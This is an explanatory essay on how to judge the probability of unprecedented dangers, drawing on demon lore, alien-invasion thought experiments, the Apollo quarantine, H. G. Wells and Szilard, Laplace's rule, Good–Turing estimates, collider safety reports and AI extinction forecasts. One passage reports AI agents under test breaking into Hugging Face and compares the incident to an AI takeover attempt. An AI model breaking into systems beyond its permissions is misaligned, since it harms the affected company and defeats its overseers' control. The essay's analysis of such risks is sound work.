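The programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski made an argument of this kind in a talk about AI. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, summarises it. He argued that people who worry about AI look suspicious from the outside because humans have a long tradition of millenarianism, the belief that the world is about to change completely. This is a fair reason to be wary of anyone who announces that the end is near, but it doesn't show what a particular machine would do. MIRI addresses Cegłowski's arguments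 on that question separately.

### The missing small successes

Sandberg's best argument against demons is that there should have been small cases by now. Traditions about summoning describe individuals doing it, as Faust does in the legend. If a summoner could raise an army, others should have managed to summon a single demon, and someone would have filmed one.

This can reverse the rise in probability that came from modesty. Suppose the sceptic has moved to 1%, and thinks that if demon armies were possible, there would be only a one in 10,000 chance of having no clear case of a single demon by now. Bayes' rule then lowers the probability to about one in a million. The one in 10,000 figure is a guess, but the sceptic can now reach a low probability without claiming that the believers are fools.

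Believers can answer that magic is subtle and acts through coincidences, so a camera wouldn't show it. Such magic may be hard to disprove, but Sandberg replies that a sceptic would still want to see statistics, and that it looks far too weak to cause a demon apocalypse.

They can also say that conditions have changed. Perhaps medieval methods could never have worked but computer-aided magic will, or perhaps the stars are only now in the right position. If so, the earlier failures would be weak evidence about future attempts. But this extra claim needs its own evidence, and people in traditions that don't expect magical knowledge to grow should accept that past failures are evidence about the future.

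The argument from small cases works only for dangers that come in different sizes, as asteroid impacts do. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones that nobody has directly observed. In 1940 nobody could have pointed to a small nuclear explosion as a warning of a big one, because a chain reaction dies out in a lump of uranium that is too small. Physicists wouldn't have expected to see small explosions, so the lack of them was no reason to feel safe.

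### Are the aliens coming, and what would they do?

People who want to make a warning look ridiculous often compare it to an alien invasion. People who want to make a warning look serious also use aliens. They can both do this because the probability that aliens harm us is the product of two other probabilities:

P(aliens come and harm us) = P(aliens come) × P(they harm us, given that they come)

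Narayanan and Kapoor ask what readers would think if the two of them predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth in the next ten years. Nobody would take the number seriously without seeing the evidence. They then imagine a forecaster who has been very accurate about elections and who announces, again without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's record shouldn't change anyone's mind, because predicting elections is too different from predicting an alien landing.

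Both examples are convincing, but neither supports the demand for demonstration. Narayanan and Kapoor say that readers would ask for evidence. A large object slowing down as it approached the Earth would be good evidence of a coming alien invasion, even if nobody had yet seen an alien or an invasion.

There is currently little reason to expect aliens to visit soon. An article on Econlib, an economics website, says that a ship from the nearest star would take 6,300 years to get here at speeds humans have reached in space. A more advanced civilisation might be faster, but it might have no reason to come. The physicist Stephen Hawking warned in 2010 that a visit could go as badly for us as Columbus's arrival did for Native Americans. Scientific American's *Alien horror* replied that even if Mars had forests of mahogany and oceans full of bluefin tuna, nobody would pay for an expedition to collect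 them, because it would be cheaper to farm the trees and fish at home. It allowed that aliens might want somewhere to live, but said this was not a very strong argument for expecting hostile ones.

In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), as retold in TIME's article *Stuart Russell*, an advanced alien civilisation emails humanity to say that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. The aliens receive an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns. The reply is absurd because the email has already established that the aliens are coming. Nobody in the story has seen an alien do any harm, but it would still be foolish to wait until somebody had.

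In *Y'all are over-complicating these AI-risk arguments* (2025), the blogger dynomight makes the visitors as unthreatening as possible apart from their intelligence. A ship is on its way with 30 aliens aboard, and no others are coming. The aliens are small and weak, have no weapons, diseases or new technology, and breed about as fast as humans do. But each has an IQ of 300. Anyone who isn't at all worried has to believe that this would definitely be fine.

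One reader answered that it would probably be fine for the first two hundred years, that the danger would grow as the alien population approached 100,000, and that humans would probably have modified themselves to keep up by then. When others suggested that the visitors should be able to multiply faster, as software can, dynomight agreed that this would be more worrying but preferred to make as few assumptions as possible, since each one gives people something else to reject. Dynomight also conceded that the argument doesn't settle any policy, because many things carry some risk and choosing what to do about them means comparing the risks with the benefits.

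Someone can consistently think that visitors with an IQ of 300 would be dangerous and still not worry about them. If the chance that they arrive this century is one in a million, and there is an even chance that they would do great harm if they came, the chance that they do great harm this century is one in two million. The thought experiments therefore support a warning about AI only if someone also shows that machines with comparable abilities are likely to be built. Equally, the fact that governments don't prepare for aliens is no reason to think that a very intelligent arrival would be harmless.

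Another reason to set aside the danger from aliens is that nobody knows what would reduce it. The economist Wim Naudé argued in 2023 that AI built by aliens could be an existential risk. He drew partly on the dark forest hypothesis, the idea that civilisations hide from or attack each other because they can't trust strangers. As a precaution, he recommended that humanity develop AI faster, which is the opposite of what most people who worry about AI built on Earth would recommend.

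### Moon germs and a comet

Officials have sometimes had to decide about dangers like these. When the Apollo 11 astronauts came back from the Moon in July 1969, NASA kept them in quarantine until 21 days after they had left the lunar surface, in case they had brought back microbes. Nobody had seen a lunar microbe, and most scientists thought the Moon was too dry, airless and exposed to radiation for anything to live there. Carl Sagan told *Time* magazine that even if scientists were 99% sure, the remaining 1% was too much to be complacent about.

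Lunar microbes were improbable, but they differed from demons in important ways. Nobody had brought anything back from the Moon before, so there was no record of failed attempts, and small cases could not have turned up earlier. The mechanism was familiar, because diseases carried from one part of the Earth to another had killed very large numbers of people. And people were about to fly to the Moon and come back covered in dust.

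As part of the precaution, technicians also tested for the danger by exposing mice, quail, fish, insects and plants to lunar material and watching for signs of disease. They found none that they could blame on lunar life, and NASA dropped the quarantine after Apollo 14. The concern was a false alarm by the definition used here, but that does not mean the decision to quarantine was wrong in 1969.

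The decision to quarantine against an unseen danger is easier to defend than the way NASA carried it out. After the capsule splashed down in the Pacific, a swimmer opened the hatch to hand the crew their isolation suits. Opening it would have let any germs out into the ocean. After studying NASA's records, the historian Dagomar Degroot concluded in 2023 that the quarantine could not have contained a dangerous microbe and that officials knew about its weaknesses while reassuring the public.

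People responded similarly to a claim about aliens in 2025. On 1 July, astronomers using a telescope in Chile spotted 3I/ATLAS, the third object from outside the solar system that had been seen passing through it. Within weeks, the Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb and two colleagues posted a paper asking whether it was alien technology, possibly hostile. They noted that its path lay within five degrees of the plane of Earth's orbit and that it would pass fairly close to Venus, Mars and Jupiter. They also called the paper largely a teaching exercise, and Loeb wrote that the object was most likely a natural comet.

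An object arriving from a random direction would have about a one in 500 chance of following a path aligned like this one. If aliens would certainly have chosen such a path, and if Loeb had named this feature before anyone saw the object, the alignment would have multiplied a small probability of alien technology by about 500, turning one in a million into one in 2,000. But he picked it out afterwards, and anyone who looks through the properties of a new object will find something unusual about it, so the true multiplier was much smaller.

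Astronomers could also check what the object was. They saw gas and dust streaming off it, including water and carbon dioxide, as they would expect from a comet. Radio astronomers listened for artificial signals and found none. In November NASA officials said it was a comet, and in December it passed the Earth at a distance of about 270 million kilometres. The observations settled the matter, so nobody needed to argue that a thing must be impossible because no one had seen one before.

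### When the danger comes from a story

A story about a danger is not evidence of whether the danger will happen. Some people mistakenly treat it as evidence that it will, and others as evidence that it won't.

*The Technology That Needs to Be Illegal Right Now*, an essay that calls superintelligent AI more dangerous than nuclear war, begins with a 1967 short story by Harlan Ellison. In the story, a military computer called AM becomes conscious, kills nearly everyone, and keeps five people alive to torture them. The essay acknowledges that this is horror fiction but says "we're building AM right now". Ellison could have written the same story whether or not real computers would ever hate anyone. The story therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and reading it should not change anyone's beliefs about computers, although it may well change how they feel.

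The essay also claims that AI developers can't fully explain how their systems work. Readers can check that claim without knowing anything about Ellison, and its relevance doesn't depend on his story.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this mistake *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* in a 2007 essay. When he brought up advanced AI, people often asked whether he meant something like *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They knew the films were invented but discussed them as if they were historical cases. One problem is that a novelist has to pick one course of events and fill in the details, and can't write that the machines will probably rebel or might do any of several things. The audience then starts from that story when it thinks about the future.

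Nick Bostrom described a related problem, good-story bias, in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. If films and novels shape our sense of what is realistic, we will overestimate the probability of dramatic dangers and underestimate that of dull ones. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity went extinct without warning and nothing took its place. That may be much more probable than a war in which human heroes fight off robots, but it would not be enjoyable to watch. Correcting for the bias means lowering our estimates for exciting dangers and raising them for boring ones. Bostrom thought this might increase the total probability we assign to these dangers.

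The opposite mistake is to dismiss a danger because it sounds like science fiction. *Malware from Space* (2018), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, was about whether a message from aliens could do damage the way a computer virus does. One reader commented that it sounded like a bad movie plot. Bad movies have been made about real dangers, such as epidemics and earthquakes, as well as impossible ones, so the resemblance is very weak evidence about whether a danger is real.

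The same reader then made the better objection that aliens who could do such a thing would defeat us whatever we did. Another reader replied that the aliens wouldn't need to be hostile. They could try to help by sending us the answers to some hard mathematical problems, such as how to factorise large numbers, and so break the encryption that global trade depends on. We are still very unlikely to receive such a message, but anyone who knows how encryption works can see that it would cause this damage, whether or not the story would make a good film.

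People sometimes go further and treat a silly story as evidence against the danger it describes. Yudkowsky answered this in another 2007 essay, *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, by quoting a remark that if the world's greatest fool says the sun is shining, that doesn't make it dark outside. A film about a robot uprising usually includes robots shaped like people, a sudden declaration of war and a small band of survivors who win. That combination is very improbable because it includes so many details, but this doesn't show that every other way of losing control of a machine is improbable too.

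### H. G. Wells and Leo Szilard

The best-known case of a story that came true is H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. In it, scientists learn to release the energy in atoms, and aeroplanes drop "atomic bombs" on the world's great cities in a war in the 1950s. The physicist Leo Szilard read the book in 1932, and in 1933 he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which made real atomic bombs possible. People often say the novel gave him the idea.

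Szilard remembered it differently. In recollections published in 1978 as *Leo Szilard: His Version of the Facts*, he said that the book made a great impression on him, but that "I didn't regard it as anything but fiction". It did not start him wondering whether such things could really happen, and he had not yet worked in nuclear physics. (He was speaking decades later, so his memory may have been imperfect.)

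H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* became useful to Leo Szilard once he had a physical reason to think that an atomic bomb was possible. He said that he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells, and so didn't want his patent on it to become public. He later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In March 1934 he sent some pages of the novel to the industrialist Hugo Hirst, with a letter saying that writers' forecasts of the industrial uses of the new physics might prove more accurate than scientists' forecasts.

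Before 1933, Szilard rightly didn't treat the novel as evidence that atomic bombs were possible. Afterwards, he was right to take them seriously even though they had appeared in fiction. The story helped him think through the consequences, but he needed physics to judge how likely the bombs were.

A careful reader in 1914 could have judged Wells's novel a little better than Szilard did in 1932. Wells took his science from *The Interpretation of Radium*, by the chemist Frederick Soddy, and dedicated the novel to that book. Soddy explained that radioactive elements hold enormous amounts of energy and release it very slowly. Measurements had already established this firmly. Nobody, including Wells, knew how to release the energy quickly. The bombs in his novel work by a made-up process and go on exploding for weeks. A careful reader could have concluded that the energy was real, that a weapon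 would follow if somebody found a way to release it quickly, and that nobody could say whether anyone would.

Wells also wrote about a Martian invasion, an invisible man and a time machine, so the atomic bombs don't show that his novels are a good guide to the future. People remember the bombs because they came true. The Martian invasion had no evidence behind it comparable to Soddy's measurements.

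### Five questions to ask

These cases suggest five questions for anyone who wants to decide whether to take an unprecedented danger seriously.

1. Has anyone tried to bring it about and failed? Failures count against the danger only if the attempts resembled what people are worried about.
2. Would small cases be visible by now? If they would, and there are none, that is strong evidence against the danger. If it has no small version, their absence means little.
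3. Does it follow from a theory that works elsewhere? Wells's bombs had Soddy's measurements behind them, whereas a demon army would need most of physics to be wrong.
4. Are people building it, or are conditions changing? A danger that depends on things that have been the same for centuries is unlikely to begin next year. If somebody is working hard to create the conditions for it, the past is a poorer guide.
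5. What explains the belief? If people would believe in the danger whether or not it was real, the fact that they believe in it is little reason to move towards them.

| Question | A demon army | An alien invasion | A film's robot uprising | A technology under development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried and failed? | Yes, for centuries | Nobody on Earth can try it | Nobody has tried the film's version | Often nobody has tried the full version |
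| Would small cases be visible? | Yes, and nobody has recorded one | Probably, as signals or probes, but a first arrival might come without them | Yes, as machines that resist control, though not with the film's details | Sometimes, in prototypes and accidents; not if the harm has a threshold |
| Follows from theory that works elsewhere? | No | Partly: life and spaceflight are possible, but the distances are vast | Partly: software can go wrong, but nothing supports the plot | Some parts may, and people can test them separately |
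| Being built, or conditions changing? | No | No sign of it | People are building robots and AI, but not the film's army | Yes |
| What explains the belief? | Tradition, and events that have other explanations | Films, and a comparison with human conquest | The film | Some mixture of evidence, interests and stories |

Demons do badly on every question, so they are easy to dismiss. The answers in the other columns are more mixed. An alien invasion does badly mainly because there is no sign that aliens are coming, and a telescope observation could quickly change that. The film's uprising does badly because of its details. Without them, it becomes the more general worry that people might lose control of a machine, which belongs in the last column.

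The fact that people are trying to develop a technology isn't enough reason to take its dangers seriously. Alchemists worked for centuries on turning lead into gold with chemicals, and inventors are still trying to build perpetual motion machines. Nobody needs to prepare for either to succeed, because both have a long record of failure and we have a good theory of why it will continue.

### Where people can still disagree

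People who accept all five questions can still answer them differently because they disagree about what counts as a small case, as the recent argument about AI shows. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Paul Christiano (2026), in the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that the incident followed almost the same course as an AI takeover attempt would. He thinks the main things missing were a view of humans as obstacles to overcome and an ambition to take over completely. A doubter could reply that those two things are exactly what makes a takeover frightening, so the incident was a large case of computer crime rather than a small case of takeover. To decide between them, one would need to know whether systems that behave as these agents did tend to develop that view and ambition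 as they become more capable, and one incident can't show that.

They may also disagree about whether a theory works elsewhere. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to humans to superintelligent machines. He says that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that his own argument needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent", in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He says later models will be more intelligent still and will at some point overtake people. This answers Pinker's complaint about the word "intelligence" better than his point about experiments, since a system could be much cleverer than people and still have to wait for experimental results.

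A theory also has to be definite before anyone can check it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that people who expect AI to destroy the world have no standard argument and no single text to which a critic could respond. The complaint is reasonable, because a critic who refutes one version may be told that the real argument is a different one. But the same complaint could apply to many true beliefs that people hold for several reasons, so a doubter still has to answer the best version of the argument.

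It should be easier to establish whether anyone is building the dangerous thing, but the answer depends on how people describe their own work. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people could lose control of it. An executive in his position knows a great deal about what his company is trying to do, but he also has reasons to make its work sound important. Trying to build something is also weaker evidence than being close to success. His statement should therefore count for more than a warning from someone whose only source is a film, but for less than a test of the systems.

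Explanations of why people believe something are the easiest to find, because believers and doubters alike can have motives and biases. The explanation for belief in demons was convincing because centuries had passed without even small confirmed cases of demons causing harm. Without such a record, knowing why people hold a belief is a reason to discount their confidence, but it can't replace examining the machine.

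## What probability can be given to something that has never happened?

Someone who decides that a danger is plausible still has to estimate how likely it is. The usual starting point is a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in similar cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk of crashing from how often similar drivers have crashed. An unprecedented danger has occurred zero times, but its probability can't be set at zero for that reason, because by that rule nothing could ever happen for the first time.

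The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a formula that avoids this. If something has happened k times in n trials, his rule of succession, as Zabell (1992) gives it in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, puts the probability that it happens on the next trial at:

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

If something has not happened in n trials, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that it will happen in the next one. The rule works as if we had seen two extra trials, one in which the thing happened and one in which it didn't. The rule follows from assuming that, before the first trial, every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely.

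Suppose someone wants to know how likely the next transformative technology is to wipe out humanity. They list the transformative technologies so far, from farming and writing to electricity and nuclear weapons, and get 20. None of them wiped out humanity, so the rule gives 1/22, or about 4.5%. Someone else thinks the list is too short and counts 1,000 inventions. None of those wiped out humanity either, so the rule gives 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. Both people used the same formula and got their facts right, but the first estimate is about 45 times the second.

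The assumption behind the rule is also hard to believe here. Before the first technology on the list of 20, the rule would have given humanity only an even chance of surviving it, and a 1 in 21 chance of surviving all 20. Since humanity did survive, either it was very lucky or the rule's starting assumption is too pessimistic. Statisticians often use another starting assumption, which gives a probability of 0.5/(n + 1) after n cases without the event. That is about 2.4% for the 20 technologies and 0.05% for the 1,000 inventions. Both figures are about half what they were under the first rule, so the ratio between them has barely changed.

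### Which past cases should count?

A reference class is the set of past cases from which someone takes a base rate, and the difficulty of choosing one is called the reference class problem. Adding 980 harmless inventions to the list lowers the estimate, but the zip fastener's good record is no reason to worry less about an engineered virus. A list of only the inventions that resemble an engineered virus would be more relevant, but it would be so short that the estimate would depend mostly on the starting assumption.

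Any estimate based on past cases depends to some degree on which cases are chosen. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suppose that an insurer's estimate of car accident risk might vary by 20% with the choice of past data, which is still accurate enough to run a business. They also quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the eurozone in 2015. No country had ever left, but Tetlock says a forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, a state withdrawing from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency. These classes may have quite different base rates, but each contains events that have actually happened.

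Doubters often suggest that the right class is the many failed predictions of the end of the world. If a historian listed 200 of them, Laplace's rule would give the next one a probability of 1/202, or about 0.5%. But the historian would have to decide whether a preacher's prediction based on scripture belongs on the same list as a physicist's warning about smoke. The list also couldn't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

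A long list of failed predictions is a reason to give the prophet's word less weight, as with belief in demons, but not to consider the danger less probable than if the prophet had said nothing.

People who worry about AI often prefer a reference class with a bad outcome, namely species that had to live alongside a newly arrived and more capable one. Many large animals died out soon after humans reached their part of the world. The comparison has obvious weaknesses, since the animals did not design the humans and could not test them first. Choosing this class also assumes that an advanced AI would be like a new species, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about.

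*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) compares many such classes to estimate how likely superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than people in every area, would be to cause human extinction by 2070. This table shows some of the results, along with the invented examples above.

| Past cases | Probability of extinction | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
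| 20 transformative technologies | 4.5% | The starting assumption supplies most of the answer |
| 1,000 inventions | 0.1% | Most of them could never have hurt many people |
| 200 failed predictions of doom (invented count) | 0.5% | It measures prophets, not dangers |
| Inventions that once seemed threatening (Freitas-Groff) | 0.61% to 6.33% | Someone has to judge which ones seemed threatening |
| Species facing a newly more capable one (Freitas-Groff) | 0% to 67% | Animals die out for reasons that may not apply to people and AI |
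| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and supernovas (Freitas-Groff) | 0% to 0.056% | An asteroid doesn't pursue goals |

The range for threatening inventions comes from the formula 0.5/(n + 1). The low figure fits a list of about 81 separate inventions, and the high figure fits the same sort of material grouped into about seven categories. Grouping the inventions therefore makes the estimated risk ten times higher, without any new information about them.

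Averaging also requires judgement, because the result depends on the method. For the species, the weighted arithmetic mean is 6.69%, while the weighted geometric mean, which gives less influence to the largest values, is 0.524%. Across all the ways of combining the classes, the probability of extinction ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Freitas-Groff's estimates of the share of humanity's present resources that AGI would come to control also vary widely, from 5% to 60%.

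Freitas-Groff calls this a rough exercise and mentions the objection that it is only "reference-class tennis", in which each side counters the other with its own favourite class. He answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that people can at least see which ones they need to reach a high or low estimate. For example, the more someone relies on what humans did to other animals, the more worried about AI they should be. This is useful for finding out why two people disagree, but it doesn't settle which class they should use. Most of the original disagreement remains when the highest estimate is more than a thousand times the lowest.

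### Expecting a surprise

Another approach is to estimate how often new kinds of disaster occur. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed a method for this kind of estimate while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Cohen and Sackrowitz (1990), in *Admissibility of Estimators of the Probability of Unobserved Outcomes*, describe the estimate as the number of species seen exactly once divided by the sample size.

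Suppose a record lists 50 disasters. Of these, 42 belong to kinds that appear at least twice, such as earthquakes and mine explosions, and the other 8 are each the only one of their kind. The probability that the next disaster is of a new kind is then about 8/50, or 16%. Each of those 8 would have been a surprise if it had come last, because the other 49 disasters include none of its kind. The estimate assumes that the next disaster will be as surprising, on average, as one picked at random from the record.

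The estimate depends on how the historian sorts the disasters. In 1919 a tank burst in Boston and a wave of molasses killed 21 people. If that is one of the 8 and the historian files it under floods, the estimate drops to 14%.

The 16% is a reason to expect some new kind of disaster, but not any particular one. If 40 people each warn of a different new kind, the 16% has to be divided among all of those and every new kind that nobody has thought of. That leaves less than 0.4% on average for each warning, so anyone who assigns a higher probability to their own needs evidence specific to it. The calculation also doesn't measure size, and the next new kind of disaster could be as small as the molasses flood.

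Zabell asks what a person should do about possibilities they haven't thought of. Cromwell's rule, the advice never to give a probability of zero, doesn't help, because it applies only to possibilities that someone has considered. For example, a traveller in an unfamiliar forest may expect to see crows but never have heard of pandas, and so hasn't judged pandas to be impossible.

In 1838 the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed adding one more category for things not yet seen. If people knew of t kinds beforehand and have seen N cases since, the probability that the next case is of a new kind is 1/(N + t + 1). Zabell describes an urn that produces these probabilities. It starts with one coloured ball for each known kind and one black ball, the "mutator". Anyone who draws a coloured ball puts it back with another of the same colour. If they draw the mutator, they put it back with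 a ball of a new colour. New colours keep appearing, but less and less often as the urn fills.

If people had known of 10 kinds of disaster before the 50 in the example, De Morgan's rule would put the chance of a new kind at 1/61, or about 1.6%, a tenth of the Good–Turing figure. The figures differ because De Morgan gave the mutator the same chance as any single coloured ball, whereas Good and Turing estimated from the record how common surprises are. In a more general version of the urn, the mutator can be heavier than the other balls, and it would have to weigh as much as about 11 of them to match the Good–Turing figure of 16%.

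De Morgan seems to have chosen his rule without much justification, but Zabell justifies it using later work by the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman. People can't assign probabilities to kinds of things they have never heard of, but they can have an opinion about the overall pattern, such as how many of the species in a forest are rare. The mathematics assumes that shuffling the order of the observations would leave their probability unchanged. That is reasonable for a naturalist walking through a forest but much less so for technology, because nobody could have had a reactor accident before there were reactors, and inventors keep introducing new things.

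In *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons* (2008), Sandberg retells Peter Taylor's story about an urn. The urn holds 10 black balls and 10 white ones, so the chance of drawing a white one is one half. Then "Taleb's demon" tampers with it. The demon may have removed balls, or added more white ones, red ones, or frogs. People can no longer calculate the chance of drawing a white ball, because they don't know what could come out.

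Sandberg noticed that most people carry on anyway, and that they change their minds very easily. His readers were probably thinking only about balls until he mentioned frogs. He suspected the same had happened with the Large Hadron Collider, since nobody was thinking about black holes until somebody brought them up. He thought that if he mentioned self-replicating meson molecules, people would begin to assign some risk to them too, although he had given them no information. He proposed doing experiments. Drawing ten ordinary balls wouldn't prove that the urn contains no frogs, he said, but it would calm us down a bit.

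People tend to think a danger more probable once they hear it named, whether or not the speaker had any reason to name it. This supports the doubters, but it also means that its absence from last year's list of dangers was not evidence that it was improbable.

### When the estimate comes from an argument

Physicists had no record of colliders destroying planets, so they estimated the risk from theory and astronomical observations. Suppose such a report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues argue that readers shouldn't simply adopt that number, because it is the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and the argument might be flawed.

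Let X stand for "the catastrophe happens" and A for "the argument is sound". Either the catastrophe happens and the argument is sound, or the catastrophe happens and the argument is not sound. These exclude each other, so their probabilities add up:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that X and A are both true is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of X given A. Doing the same for "not A" gives the formula:

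P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Now suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. Suppose also that even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. Then:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong. If the physicists refined their calculation and got one in a trillion instead, the overall probability would still be about one in a million.

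The chance of a serious flaw may even be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model that estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Studies of hospitals imply that staff get the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of cases, even though lives depend on it. Physicists are probably better at arithmetic than hospital staff and have more time to check their work, but their error rate is perhaps not thousands of times lower.

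An argument can also be wrong because its theory or model leaves something out, even if the arithmetic is correct. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin wrongly calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was keeping it warm. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had a good theory but left one reaction out of their model. The bomb released 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

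### The collider reports

For the collider in New York, a group of physicists put the risk of a dangerous strangelet at less than two in a billion per year of running. According to Ord and colleagues, the physicists' calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they reported. The safety case did have a flaw, because it overlooked the observation selection effect, but Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate was even lower, so correcting the flaw revealed no added danger.

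That history bears on the hardest number in the formula to estimate, P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. This chance can be small, since a mistake in the proof that a bridge is safe doesn't make the bridge fall down. Ord and colleagues accept that few people would claim to know what value to use, so they calculated how low it would have to be for the LHC to be an acceptable risk. The destruction of the Earth would kill 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. If society would tolerate an expected loss of up to 1,000 lives from the experiment, the probability of destruction must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X | not A) must then be below 0.15%.

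They thought it would be too bold to assume such a low figure without an argument for it, and concluded that the safety report should not settle the question. A physicist might well reply that 0.15% is not low for something that requires several strange hypotheses to be true at once. This is fair, but it is a new argument for safety and could also contain a mistake.

The best remedy is to have several arguments that don't depend on each other. Physicists had three for why black holes from the LHC would not be dangerous: they would evaporate at once; if they didn't, the Earth's survival ruled out dangerous charged ones; and the survival of dense stars ruled out neutral ones that grow fast enough to matter. All three have to fail before anyone is in danger. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, and the mistakes would be unrelated, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a million.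 But if a single misunderstanding of gravity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of spoiling all three, the chance that they all fail can't be lower than that, however many arguments of the same sort the physicists add. Hansson's two safety valves, which the same fire could ruin, have the same problem. Ord and colleagues therefore also recommend that other people redo the calculations, and that a "red team" try to show that the danger is real while a "blue team" tries to assess it objectively.

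### Does uncertainty cut both ways?

When a report puts a risk at one in a billion, the chance that its argument is wrong can raise a reader's estimate far more than it can lower it. The true risk can be at most one in a billion below the reported one, while almost any other value the reader might fall back on is higher. Ord and colleagues agree that, for an arbitrary estimate, a flawed argument could overstate the risk as easily as understate it. If a report gives a risk of 10%, for example, the chance that it is mistaken could move a reader's estimate either way.

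The same reasoning lowers very high estimates, so anyone who uses the formula against a confident safety report also has to use it against a confident prediction of disaster. Suppose someone has a long argument that a technology is 99% certain to destroy humanity, and a reader gives the argument a 1 in 2 chance of being sound. If the reader would put the risk at 1% without the argument, the formula gives 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 50%.

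The formula can also seem to rule out harmless acts. Nobody can be completely certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so perhaps we should never drop one. Ord and colleagues answer that, since there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. The LHC was different because physicists had described specific ways it could cause a disaster and then had to argue against them.

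People who know little about a possible event can greatly overestimate its probability. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. Ed doesn't know much about volcanoes and thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that it won't erupt, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Ed has behaved as if everything he knows nothing about must have at least a 1 in 20 chance of happening. We can all be confident that Vladimir Putin won't slip on a banana peel and die next year, even though nobody can calculate the chance that he will.

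The probability of the disaster if the argument is wrong, P(X | not A), therefore limits how much the argument's possible error can raise a tiny estimate. That probability has to be based on what people know about the danger apart from the argument, not on a wish to sound modest.

### Can anyone estimate the risk of extinction from AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has a good way to estimate these probabilities for AI. They say a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail in this case.

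A forecaster could use induction, which means estimating from past cases. Critics of AI risk forecasts think the cases people have tried, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, are no guide to whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A forecaster could also deduce a probability from a theory. This works for asteroids, because physics relates the size of an impact to the damage, but nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and government. Without suitable past cases or a theory, the forecaster has to offer a subjective probability, which the critics describe as a guess.

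They would say the same of the method in the collider example. If forecasters must allow for the chance that their own model is wrong, their final number will be a guess, because no model can estimate the probability that it is itself mistaken. Ord and colleagues themselves say that accurate values are out of reach. They claim only that crude ones are enough to show when a reported risk is implausibly low.

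The guesses do vary a great deal. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 89 experts tried to persuade each other about threats to humanity. These were their estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Low end (25th percentile) | Median | High end (75th percentile) |
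|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives a wider range for the same tournament, from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. Few participants changed their minds, despite months of discussion and payments for persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned, to find out why they disagreed. Narayanan and Kapoor report that many of the disagreements stemmed from differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

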